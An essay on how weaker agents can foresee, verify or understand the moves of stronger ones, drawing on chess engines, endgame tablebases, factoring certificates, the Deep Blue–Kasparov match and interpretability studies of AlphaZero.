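# Checking and understanding superhuman moves after the fact

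## Foreseeing, checking and understanding a stronger agent's actions

When one agent is much better than another at a task, the weaker one usually cannot predict what the stronger one will do, but it may still be able to check or understand an action after seeing it. How much it can check or understand matters when people rely on, or compete with, something more capable than themselves. AI safety theorists have mostly treated this question in the abstract. Chess players face it every day, and Go players, algorithm designers, cryptographers and mathematicians have faced it more recently.

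An engine is a program that plays chess or Go, and the strongest chess engines play far better than any person. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, puts Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, at 2853. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a list of computer ratings that had the free engine Stockfish at 3652 in April 2026. People and programs have separate rating lists, so the difference is only a rough measure of the gap.

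A chess player who loses to an engine can come to understand moves she didn't foresee by replaying the game with the engine running. Some look obvious once she sees them, and others make sense after she tries the reply she had in mind and watches it fail. A few may stay mysterious even though she lost to them. In *The Engine Is An Oracle*, a post on Lichess, a player who reviews about four of his own fast games a day with an engine says his usual reaction is "Yeah, I didn't see that, but it's obviously right." When he doesn't understand a move, he plays on for a few moves to see how the engine responds, and he almost always works it out. This is one player's account of his own understanding, which people tend to overrate, and he adds that stronger players find this easier.

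### Vingean uncertainty

Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, in the 1990s. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play those moves yourself and do exactly as well. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must sometimes fail to predict it. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, generalises this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its exact moves, but they had good reason to expect it to win. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of being unsure of a smarter agent's next action and confident of the outcome.

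Vingean uncertainty is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it. In his later essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described writers who tried to extrapolate technology and felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vingean uncertainty is a milder idea, since we can still foresee the outcome.

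Confidence about the outcome comes from knowing how Deep Blue chooses its moves, which you cannot express as odds on its next move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows this by comparing Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that draws each move at random from the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's legal moves. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but your forecast of the game is very different. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and your prospects are worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

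The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive if your friend wants to get you there and knows the city well enough. One commenter on the essay thought this was unremarkable, because if you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. That seems to me to describe the pattern correctly, and it shows that the prediction depends on knowing what the system aims for and that it can achieve it.

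Predicting the outcome of a stronger agent's actions requires knowing its goal. In chess, the rules define the goal. For other agents, Nick Bostrom has argued that working out what values they will hold would be enough to predict a good deal about the world they bring about (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2019, *Unpredictability of AI*).

Yampolskiy also restates the Deep Blue argument as a proof by contradiction about superintelligence. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as it is. The proof rules out only complete and consistent prediction, and he grants that people may still do better than chance. They do much better in chess, where Yosha Chess' *Oracle* reports that amateurs rated between 1100 and 1900 played Stockfish's first choice 39% of the time. An amateur's best guess at Stockfish's move is normally the move she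 would choose herself, so 39% is a fair estimate of how often she would predict it, counting easy moves.

Some evidence also links predicting an engine better with playing better. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict how Stockfish would value each legal move. The networks then played the move with the highest predicted value, without looking ahead. In a tournament among programs, the networks with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters were rated 2025, 2259 and 2299. The largest reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but was still weaker than Stockfish.

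However, an agent can be hard to predict without being strong. Ordinary human players are far weaker than chess engines, yet programs built to predict their moves are wrong almost half the time. *Otter* (2026) reports 55.57% accuracy for its own model in validation, and 53.25% for Maia 2, an earlier model trained on 169 million human games.

### Five abilities

The club player going back over her loss is exercising several abilities that are easy to run together:

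- Anticipation is predicting an agent's specific action before the agent takes it.
- Recognition is seeing that an action is good when somebody shows it to you beforehand.
- Verification is establishing that an action or result is correct, or does what its maker claims, whether or not you know why.
- Comprehension is knowing why it works, well enough to explain it and use the idea elsewhere.
- Timeliness is managing any of these while the answer can still make a difference.

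A reader's comment under Arbital's entry on Vinge's Principle describes a way to foresee a move with almost no understanding or checking of it. In principle, a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get its exact move, though the commenter concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. (The entry itself is about prediction without machine aid.) The person would still have no idea what the move was for. Nor does predicting a move imply that it is good, since a program that predicts human players well has to predict their mistakes too.

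You can recognize a correct answer without having foreseen it, as when you turn to the back of a puzzle book. You can also check a move without understanding it. Our club player can try every reply she can think of against the engine's strange move and lose each time. After enough attempts she has good evidence that the move is sound, but she may still be unable to say what it does. Conversely, a player can understand the idea behind a sacrifice, for example that it drags the king into the open, without having calculated whether it works. Until she does the calculation, she can't claim to know why the sacrifice works, because it may not work, however convincing the idea sounds.

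Even the best players can miss a move for lack of time, though everything they need to find it is on the board. In an interview with ChessBase (2022), Carlsen went back over a game against Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa, who had missed a combination that would have forced a draw. Carlsen had not seen it either. "With seconds on the clock, that's really tough to find," he said.

A weak player can benefit from a strong move without being able to foresee, check or understand it. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) set two weak versions of Stockfish, both rated 1500, against each other and let a version rated 3190 choose some of White's moves. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, White averaged 0.515 without help, 0.705 with one strong move at a well-chosen moment, and 0.822 with two. The weak engine resumed its own play after each strong move, so it didn't need to understand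 the move to benefit. It did need someone else to choose the moment, since five strong moves at random moments raised White's average only to 0.585.

### Actions nobody would recognise in advance

People can fail to anticipate an agent to different degrees, and Yudkowsky captures the important difference by distinguishing ordinary from strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in the ordinary sense when people cannot think of all the options it might use. The classic reason is that the agent is smarter than they are, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* allows for others. A program that searches a part of the problem people find difficult may surprise them even if it is less competent overall. The problem can disappear in a very simple domain. People can play perfect tic-tac-toe, for example, so even a much smarter opponent cannot outplay them if it acts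 only within the game.

Strong uncontainability means that people would not recognise an agent's best strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's example is somebody in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. He might not have thought of running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but he could understand the suggestion. If he saw a sketch of an air conditioner, though, he would have no reason to think it a smart solution, because he doesn't know the facts that make it one.

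The example assumes that nobody runs the air conditioner and nobody explains how it works. If somebody runs it, the observer feels cold air and can verify that it cools a room, though he understands it no better than before. If somebody teaches him how pressure relates to temperature and how a motor can drive a compressor, he may come to understand it too. The example therefore establishes a limit on recognition, but leaves open what he could verify or understand afterwards. A trial run is only useful if the machine can be safely run and switched off again, which is not true of an action that nobody can undo.

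Chess fits this picture imperfectly because both players know all the rules. A person who cannot see the point of an engine's move has not calculated far enough, and may come to understand it by playing out the variations. The medieval observer lacks facts about the world, so studying the sketch or reasoning from what he already believes is unlikely to help him.

Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's arguments for and against expecting the medieval situation often. The arguments in favour are that some domains, mainly human psychology, are rich and only partly known, and past discoveries in them have often been surprising. People in the 10th century also could not have imagined everything the 20th century could do, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. But people know some domains very well, and we can be confident that even an arbitrarily smart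 agent will not turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. I think these arguments support judging each domain separately rather than drawing a general conclusion.

Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* that discarding every solution people cannot fully comprehend in advance would waste much of what AI systems can do. They cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked unintelligible but later won praise as ingenious.

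### Certificates

Sometimes an answer comes with evidence that makes recognition unnecessary. In about 1960 the mathematician Carl Pomerance, then at high school, entered a contest that gave him five minutes to factor 8051. He could have tried possible divisors up to about 90, the square root of 8051. But he suspected a clever shortcut, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late, and missed the problem. As Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, explains, the shortcut was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49:

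8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Finding the factors takes a search or an idea. A contestant who tries the primes in order makes 22 failed divisions before reaching 83. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, and anyone who can do it can be certain of the result. The pair of factors is a certificate, which is evidence that lets a checker confirm an answer with far less work than finding it.

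Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 to check the answer doesn't learn how the factors were found. The finder may have used trial division, spotted the difference of squares, or made up the problem by multiplying the two numbers. The multiplication also doesn't establish that 83 and 97 are prime, which needs a separate check. Nor does it show when the shortcut will work again, which someone who understands the trick would know. Pomerance notes that the shortcut is quick only when the two factors are close together. For his other example, 2041 = 13 × 157, the same method has to try every square from 46² to 85², a total of 40 attempts, whereas trial division finds a factor at the sixth prime.

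The economist William Stanley Jevons saw the asymmetry between finding an answer and checking it in the 1870s. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland quote his challenge to readers to find two numbers whose product is 8,616,460,799, which he thought nobody but himself would ever know. He was wrong. The numbers are 89,681 and 96,079, which a reader can confirm by multiplying them by hand.

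Certificates can also show that something is impossible. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that every link runs between the groups. This is like seating guests at two tables so that no two enemies share one. If a seating exists, the seating plan is its own certificate. If none exists, a program can return a closed loop with an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Assigning tables alternately around the loop puts the last guest at the same table as the first, who is an enemy. McConnell and colleagues insist that the user must understand why the loop proves that no seating exists. The user can then accept the answer without understanding the program or knowing why such a loop exists whenever a seating is impossible.

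Factoring and seating plans are convenient examples. Complexity theory studies how far other problems resemble them, and the question is much disputed. In mathematics, the corresponding tool is a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The formal proof is the certificate, and people can rely on it without having followed the argument.

A chess move can have a certificate too. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an engine that justifies giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. A complete demonstration has to cover every defence, so it branches at each of the opponent's turns. A program could check every branch, but Yampolskiy worries that proofs of this kind can grow too long for any person to survey.

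## Perfect chess endgame play and the masters who studied it

A tablebase is a computed table giving the best moves, and the result of perfect play, for every chess position with few pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts tablebases, which are perfect but cover only a small part of chess, with engines, which play strong moves in any position but usually can't guarantee that those moves are best. Complete tablebases now exist for endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Strong players have spent decades trying to understand what tablebases contain.

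### Working backwards from checkmate

Engines search forwards from the position on the board, but a tablebase program works backwards from checkmate, a method called retrograde analysis. The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed it for chess in 1965, and Thomas Ströhlein applied it to several endings with three and four pieces in his doctoral thesis of 1970.

King and queen against a lone king makes a convenient example. Leaving out mirror images, the pieces can stand in about 40,000 ways. The program lists them all, once with each side to move, and then numbers them in rounds:

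- Positions where Black is checkmated get a 0.
- Positions where White has a move leading to a 0 get a 1.
- Positions where every legal move by Black leads to a 1 get a 2.
- Positions where White has no quicker win but can reach a 2 get a 3, and so on.

Suppose the white king is on c6, the white queen on h7 and the black king on c8, with Black to move. The black king can go only to b8, where the queen mates on b7, or to d8, where the queen mates on d7. Both moves lead to a position with a 1, so this position gets a 2. If the white king is on c5 instead and White is to move, the position gets a 3, because White can move the king to c6.

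The numbers count half-moves, and a half-move is one player's turn. The program stops when a round numbers no new positions, and any position still without a number is a draw. In larger endings, a capture or pawn promotion changes the set of pieces, so the program first needs the tables for the endings that result.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, used this method at Bell Laboratories to analyze king and queen against king and rook. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) recounts that the ending has 1.9 million positions and that the analysis took a mainframe half a day. The method assigned a number to more than 1.7 million of them, the highest being 61. With perfect play, the side with the queen therefore needs at most 31 moves to give mate or win the rook.

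### Checking the table

Anyone can test an entry in the table by looking one move ahead. If the table gives a win in 15 half-moves, some move must lead to a position that the opponent loses in 14, and no move may win faster. If it gives a loss in 14, every move must lead to a win for the opponent, and the slowest of those wins must take 13. If it gives a draw and the game isn't already over, as it is in stalemate, some move must lead to another draw, and no move may lead to a position that the opponent loses.

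If every entry passes, the whole table is correct. The number of half-moves left until mate falls by one with each half-move of a win, so a win has to end in checkmate. In a drawn position, each player can always move to another draw, so neither can force a win. Without the numbers, a table could list one position as a win for White because it leads to a second position listed as lost for Black, and list the second as lost because all Black's moves lead back to the first. Both entries would pass the check, even though White would never give mate.

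*Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a separate program that made this comparison for every position in a simpler board game. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) sets out a similar procedure for proving that a table of chess moves always wins. It also describes a proof that combines general claims about a strategy, such as a property that White's moves preserve and a reason why the game must end. Readers can learn something about why the strategy wins from this second kind of proof, but not from a check of every entry.

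A checking program that has the same mistake about the rules as the original program would miss the error, so programmers also compare tables made independently. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes tables written from scratch for two small endings. The researchers compared the number of positions with a public count made by someone else, and the longest win with the one Ströhlein found in 1970.

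All this establishes only that the table is correct for the rules and goal its makers chose. Some tables ignore the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a "win" in the table may be a draw in a tournament. In 1988 the international chess federation allowed 75 moves in several endings because tablebases had revealed longer wins, but it withdrew the exceptions in 1992. Perfect play may also not be what the user wants. Friedel reports that Thompson's program sometimes gave away its extra material in drawn positions, since the result was a draw either way.

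### The longest wins

Each extra piece has made the longest forced win much longer. The figures below are from Haworth's *Chess Endgame Records* (2013), converted from half-moves.

| Pieces | Ending (each side also has a king) | Longest forced mate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pawn against rook | 43 moves |
| 5 | Two pawns against pawn | 127 moves |
| 6 | Rook and knight against two knights | 262 moves |
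| 7 | Queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight | 549 moves |

The six-piece record goes back to Lewis Stiller's work in 1991. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller, 1996) gives its length as 243 moves, counting to the point where the position becomes a simpler won ending. Thompson and Peter Karrer later found that the shortest route to mate takes 262. With seven pieces, Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a win of 290 moves in 2005 and one of 517 in 2006, again counting to a simpler ending. A team at Moscow State University found the 549-move mate in 2012. In ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), Bourzutschky points out that this record starts with an easy phase in which White promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves, and that the real difficulty begins there.

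The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé, who has followed these records for years, called replaying the 262-move win an eerie experience. He thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than a beginner, and compared the experience to "being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian". A rough grasp of the plan would not be enough to win either. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) reports that in most cases the slightest inaccuracy by White leads to an immediate draw.

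The 549-move win has 1,097 half-moves, and Krabbé wrote that there were "at least 1000 that I could never understand". He took the positions after Black's 100th, 200th, 300th, 400th and 500th moves and asked whether it should at least be possible to put them in the right order. To him they all looked equally far from a win, and Black seemed freer after 400 moves than after 200. This is one man's impression, but the test is a good one because anyone who understood White's plan should see progress over a hundred moves. Haworth hoped that analysts could perhaps explain such lines by chess principles, but Krabbé was doubtful ("Very perhaps, I'm afraid").

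### Eight pieces in 2026

The longest eight-piece win Bourzutschky has found takes 584 moves to reach a simpler ending, well short of the 1,000 moves that people had expected. His search covered only endings without pawns.

In February 2026 the free chess site Lichess announced a partial eight-piece tablebase, also Bourzutschky's work. Lichess' *Op1* explains that it covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path on the same file. These are only 1.3% of the roughly 3.8 × 10¹⁶ eight-piece positions, but about half of the ones that players reach. One comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that a bishop move into the corner was Black's only way to draw, which the tablebase confirms instantly.

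The complete set is much further off. In May 2026, Ronald de Man, who created the most widely used tablebase format, announced a program that could in principle build it on ordinary hardware. Posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, he said he had made two of the 2,520 tables, and the statistics for one matched Bourzutschky's. He estimated that the full set would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes and didn't expect anyone to finish it by the end of 2030. In the same thread, Koistinen (2026) roughly estimated that it would take three years using 150 hard disks. De Man thought this far too optimistic and said that a single machine like his would need many decades.

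### Queen against rook

Before Thompson computed his table, players considered queen against rook a fairly easy win. In the late 1970s, his chess machine Belle used the table to defend with the rook against Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion. Browne had fifty moves to win from one of the two hardest positions in the ending. Perfect play would have won in 31, but according to DavidMMIX, in *Browne v Belle*, he conceded a draw after 45.

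Browne studied the ending and came back for a second game in 1978. This time he won the rook on the fiftieth move, the last one the rule allowed. DavidMMIX attributes the win to repeated zugzwang, where a player would be safe if he could pass but has to make a move that damages his position. Since no win in this ending needs more than 31 moves, Browne was still playing imperfectly, but he had learned a method that worked against a perfect defender.

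Other strong players had the same trouble. Friedel once had Karpov and Kasparov try together to win with the queen in a press room, and they failed, though the attempt was hurried. Peter Leko, then 14 and staying at Friedel's house, also failed at first. He worked out a strategy in his head in bed that night and beat the computer at breakfast with what Friedel calls flawless play. This account relies on Friedel's memory, but it suggests that a player can sometimes recover the main idea of a perfect solution quickly, without memorising the table.

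### Two bishops against a knight

Two bishops against a knight proved much harder to learn. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling published a defensive set-up near the corner that they believed would secure a draw, and players accepted this for over a century. Thompson's five-piece tables showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate.

John Roycroft, a British expert on composed endgames, studied this table in the 1980s with the AI researcher Donald Michie. They wanted to know whether a specialist could turn a perfect table into knowledge he could use at the board. The win is easy to outline. White drives the defender out of the corner set-up and then stops him from rebuilding it in another corner. The long manoeuvres in between are difficult because the bishops' best squares follow no simple rule. Roycroft made progress over a long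 period of study but did not master the ending.

Michie explained why such tables are hard to learn from. A tablebase needs an enormous memory but hardly any calculation, while a program that only searches needs the reverse. People are limited in both, so they can use knowledge only if it makes modest demands on each. Michie called this range the human window. It includes a few dozen rules that a player can remember and apply with a little calculation, but not a list of 1.9 million positions, however accurate.

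Storing the answers in a neural network does not necessarily make them easier to understand. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* notes that a table with one exact-match row per position is already a simple network, and describes networks built this way for both of its chess endings. Such a network plays perfectly but contains no general idea that a person could learn.

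### Turning tables into rules

The English grandmaster John Nunn did more than anyone to turn tablebases into advice for players. His three books based on detailed tablebase analysis, first published in the 1990s, cover rook endings, minor-piece endings (those with bishops and knights) and pawnless endings. Explaining even small endings to people took whole books, though Thompson's mainframe solved queen against rook in half a day.

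With a tablebase, an analyst can check as many unplayed moves as they like. If they don't see why the king must go to one square, they can try the neighbouring square and find out what goes wrong. The reason is often a mutual zugzwang, a position in which each player would do better if the other had to move. For example, in a 2001 study by Harold van der Heijden, White draws by moving the king to b4 but not to b5, because of a mutual zugzwang that may arise three moves later. The trainer Mark Dvoretsky was sure that van der Heijden had found the position with Thompson's database. A player who has seen the zugzwang can understand the king move and look for the same idea in other games.

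Such study produces guidelines and key positions, along with many exceptions, and most of it concerns endings with five pieces or fewer. Play in these endings is therefore fully verified but only partly understood, and how much study helps varies a great deal. One night was enough for Leko to understand a four-piece ending, but long study was not enough for Roycroft with five pieces. In a seven-piece ending, Krabbé couldn't tell whether White was making progress. These cases involve different people and different endings, so they don't establish a trend, but they do show that perfect, fully checked play can be anywhere from easy to hopeless to understand.

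### A small closed game

A player studying a tablebase has advantages that are rare outside games. She knows all the rules, she can take back a move and try another as often as she likes, and nobody can dispute a checkmate. A doctor considering an unfamiliar treatment may have only one chance to try it, and may disagree with colleagues about what counts as success. The ease of checking a tablebase is therefore weak evidence that people could check a stronger agent's actions in medicine or politics.

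The failures to understand perfect endgame play may not generalize either. The record wins are extreme cases, because programs found them by picking the longest from billions or trillions of positions. Krabbé doubted that endings like Stiller's would ever occur in a real game. A stronger agent working on a practical problem might use ideas that are much easier to explain.

Tablebases can't cover most of chess. Thompson told Friedel that storing the solution for all 32 pieces would require dismantling a planetary system. For a strange move in the middle of a game, the best available check is usually an engine's evaluation, which can be wrong.

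## Chess engines from Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Both engines and the people who interpret their moves can make mistakes. The best-known case comes from the match of May 1997, in which Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue was losing with the black pieces when it moved a rook to d1 on move 44 (written 44...Rd1). This made its position worse, and its team resigned a move later.

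### A move without a reason

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, says in Foo's radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014) that the computer had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but at the last second a bug made it play a random one. Campbell heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out the logic. According to an essay on the match by Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, the statistician Nate Silver later argued that Kasparov took the move for a sign of "superior intelligence" and lost confidence.

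The evidence for the bug is good. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, one participant quotes a book by Campbell's colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu. Hsu wrote that the intended move was rook to f5. The bug, which involved the program's time management, had already made a junior version of Deep Blue give away a pawn in a training game. A member of the team fixed it the night after game 1.

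Its effect on Kasparov is much less certain. Campbell calls his own account a theory and says he doesn't know whether it is true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov thought the idea ridiculous. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, dismissed it on the forum as "idle speculation". But at least one expert did come up with a profound reason for the random move. Another forum participant pointed out that Hyatt, before he accepted that there had been a bug, had suggested that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move Deep Blue saw, which would have required an extraordinarily deep search.

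### Kasparov's suspicion of game 2

Kasparov planned to confuse the computer in the second game. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich recall in *A new era* that he chose an opening variation that Deep Blue would not find in its database. Greengard says he also set the kind of trap that computers had always fallen for, but Deep Blue avoided it. Kasparov expected it to move its queen to b6 (37.Qb6), which he believed would win a pawn, but it moved a bishop to e4 instead (37.Be4). He didn't believe a computer would do this, and he accused IBM of letting a person intervene.

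Eight moves later Kasparov resigned. That night his fans concluded that he could have drawn, though the Chessprogramming wiki describes the position only as possibly drawn. "How could something play like God, then play like an idiot," Greengard asked. He said Kasparov was sure that a computer playing so well would never have allowed a draw.

Writers have since mixed up the two games. An article reposted by Chess Daily News quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan on an "incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead", and attributes the move to the bug. But Deep Blue was losing when it played 44...Rd1, so Seirawan was probably describing a move from game 2.

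IBM turned down a rematch, dismantled Deep Blue, and released its detailed logs only afterwards. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* says that this did nothing to calm suspicions, and that people who studied the logs found several big mistakes by the machine.

### How players check an engine's move

Hyatt used the log to examine 37.Be4, and his analysis is a good example of how players check a move they don't understand.

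People checking an engine's move usually start by comparing it with the move a person would have played. Engines score positions in pawns, so +1 means that White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn. Crafty also chose 37.Qb6 at first, scoring it +1.13. After about six seconds, as Crafty searched further ahead, that score began to drop, eventually to +0.51, and it switched to 37.Be4, at +0.70. This kind of comparison shows only which move one engine rates higher and by how much. A difference of 0.19 pawns is too small to show that 37.Qb6 is a mistake.

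The player can then try the rejected move and see how the engine answers it. This is often the most useful step, because the player learns exactly what she overlooked. Crafty first predicted that Black would exchange a pair of rooks and retreat the bishop, after which White does win a pawn. A deeper search showed that Black can bring the other rook to a8 instead, which leads to the exchange of all the rooks and both queens. One good reply is enough to spoil a move, provided it works against everything the other side can try next.

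Following the variation further may lead to a position a person can judge without help. Crafty's line ends with some pawns and one bishop on each side, with the bishops on squares of opposite colours. Players know that such endings are often drawn even when one side is a pawn or two ahead, so they can see why White might avoid this one. A single line isn't a proof, because it leaves out the alternatives along the way, and in the middle of a game there are usually too many to cover.

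People therefore rely on a second engine when the variations don't lead to anything clear. Deep Blue's log records much the same change as Crafty's. When Deep Blue searched one level deeper, its score for 37.Qb6 fell from 55 to 32 on its own scale, and it switched to 37.Be4, which it scored at 37. The agreement shows that Kasparov was wrong to think no computer would choose 37.Be4. It doesn't prove that nobody at IBM intervened, but it removes his main reason for suspecting that someone did. It is weaker evidence that 37.Be4 is the best move, because two engines that search in similar ways may miss the same things.

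The same routine would have helped with 44...Rd1. Hsu said the move lost instantly, whereas the intended rook move would have prolonged the game. A player who compares the two moves finds nothing that needs a deep explanation.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers have also looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people would recognise. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability and predicts the result of the game. A search uses the network repeatedly to explore continuations before AlphaZero picks a move.

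In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied AlphaZero's network without its search. They treated a concept as a function that assigns a number to each position. For example, "has both bishops" is 1 or 0, while mobility is a score for how freely a side's pieces can move. They took many concepts from the code Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions and wrote 116 more themselves.

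They then fed the network positions from human games and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes at each of its 20 layers. For each concept and layer they fitted a probe, which is a simple formula for predicting the concept from the activations:

g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations at that layer, and w and b are weights fitted on up to 100,000 positions. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the result into a probability. Fitting pushes most of these weights to zero and leaves the network unchanged. The researchers kept the probe simple because a more powerful one might compute the concept itself, and its accuracy would then reveal nothing about AlphaZero. They tested the probes on 30,000 new positions and compared them with probes fitted to the raw board position and to an untrained network.

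The probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network. In an earlier version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation had an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer of a well-trained network, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Another probe could tell whether the opponent was threatening mate in one, which suggests the network looks at least one move ahead. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's expected result using only the number of pieces on each side, the weights settled close to the piece values beginners learn.

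AlphaZero also seems to have learned chess concepts in a sensible order. It learned the value of the pieces first, and king safety and mobility later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training and reached a similar conclusion before he saw the other results.

However, a successful probe doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept, because the probe may have detected something that merely tends to accompany it. A natural test would be to change one concept and leave everything else alone, but changing one chess concept often changes others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king, so moving the queen to save it from capture would put the king in check. Some concepts, including some about pawns, didn't show up at all, and most of the patterns the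 researchers extracted from the later layers remain unexplained.

Knowing how AlphaZero was trained isn't enough to predict its choices. Four training runs produced networks with two different main replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two networks gave about 90% probability to one defence (92.8% and 88.9%), and the other two gave a similar probability to another (89.2% and 85.8%). Many experts consider the two defences equally good.

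### Searching for ideas that people lack

The probes could find only concepts that people had already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that people had not defined and teach them to grandmasters. They represented a concept as a vector v, which gives a weight to each activation in a layer.

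Since nobody had labelled these concepts, the researchers used AlphaZero's search as a source of examples. In any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. If a concept explains the preference, there should be more of it along the preferred line. The researchers therefore looked for the vector with the smallest total weight that satisfies

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t,

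where z⁺(t) stands for the activations t steps into the preferred line and z⁻(t) for those in a rejected line. For something AlphaZero tries to avoid, they reversed the inequality. They compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different points.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where the final AlphaZero disagreed with a version 75 Elo points weaker. They also focused on two layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The researchers treat the number of directions as a rough proxy for how many concepts the games contain.

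When there are thousands of activations, some vector will almost always satisfy a few comparisons, so finding one means little. The method therefore depends heavily on two filters.

The teachability filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. The researchers collected more positions that fitted the same vector and chose an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of them. They trained the early version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a comparison, helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

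The novelty filter measured how well the researchers could rebuild the vector from patterns in each set of games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of concepts passed both filters. A positive score means a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it doesn't prove that no grandmaster knows the idea. They accept that a new concept may closely resemble familiar ones, and that judging novelty is partly subjective.

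### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles, each a position with AlphaZero's move as the solution. They removed puzzles with known solutions and those where AlphaZero's evaluation was unstable. They also had AlphaZero play on against itself to see whether the results matched its evaluation, though this partly used the program to check its own answers.

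An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the participants as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world championship titles. Each worked at home on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

- In phase 1, they spent about two hours solving puzzles without help.
- In phase 2, they spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main lines.
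- In phase 3, they spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between phases 1 and 3 and never told the players what the concepts were. A correct move didn't count if the player's comments gave the wrong reasons for it. The researchers reported the scores without identifying the players.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
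| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

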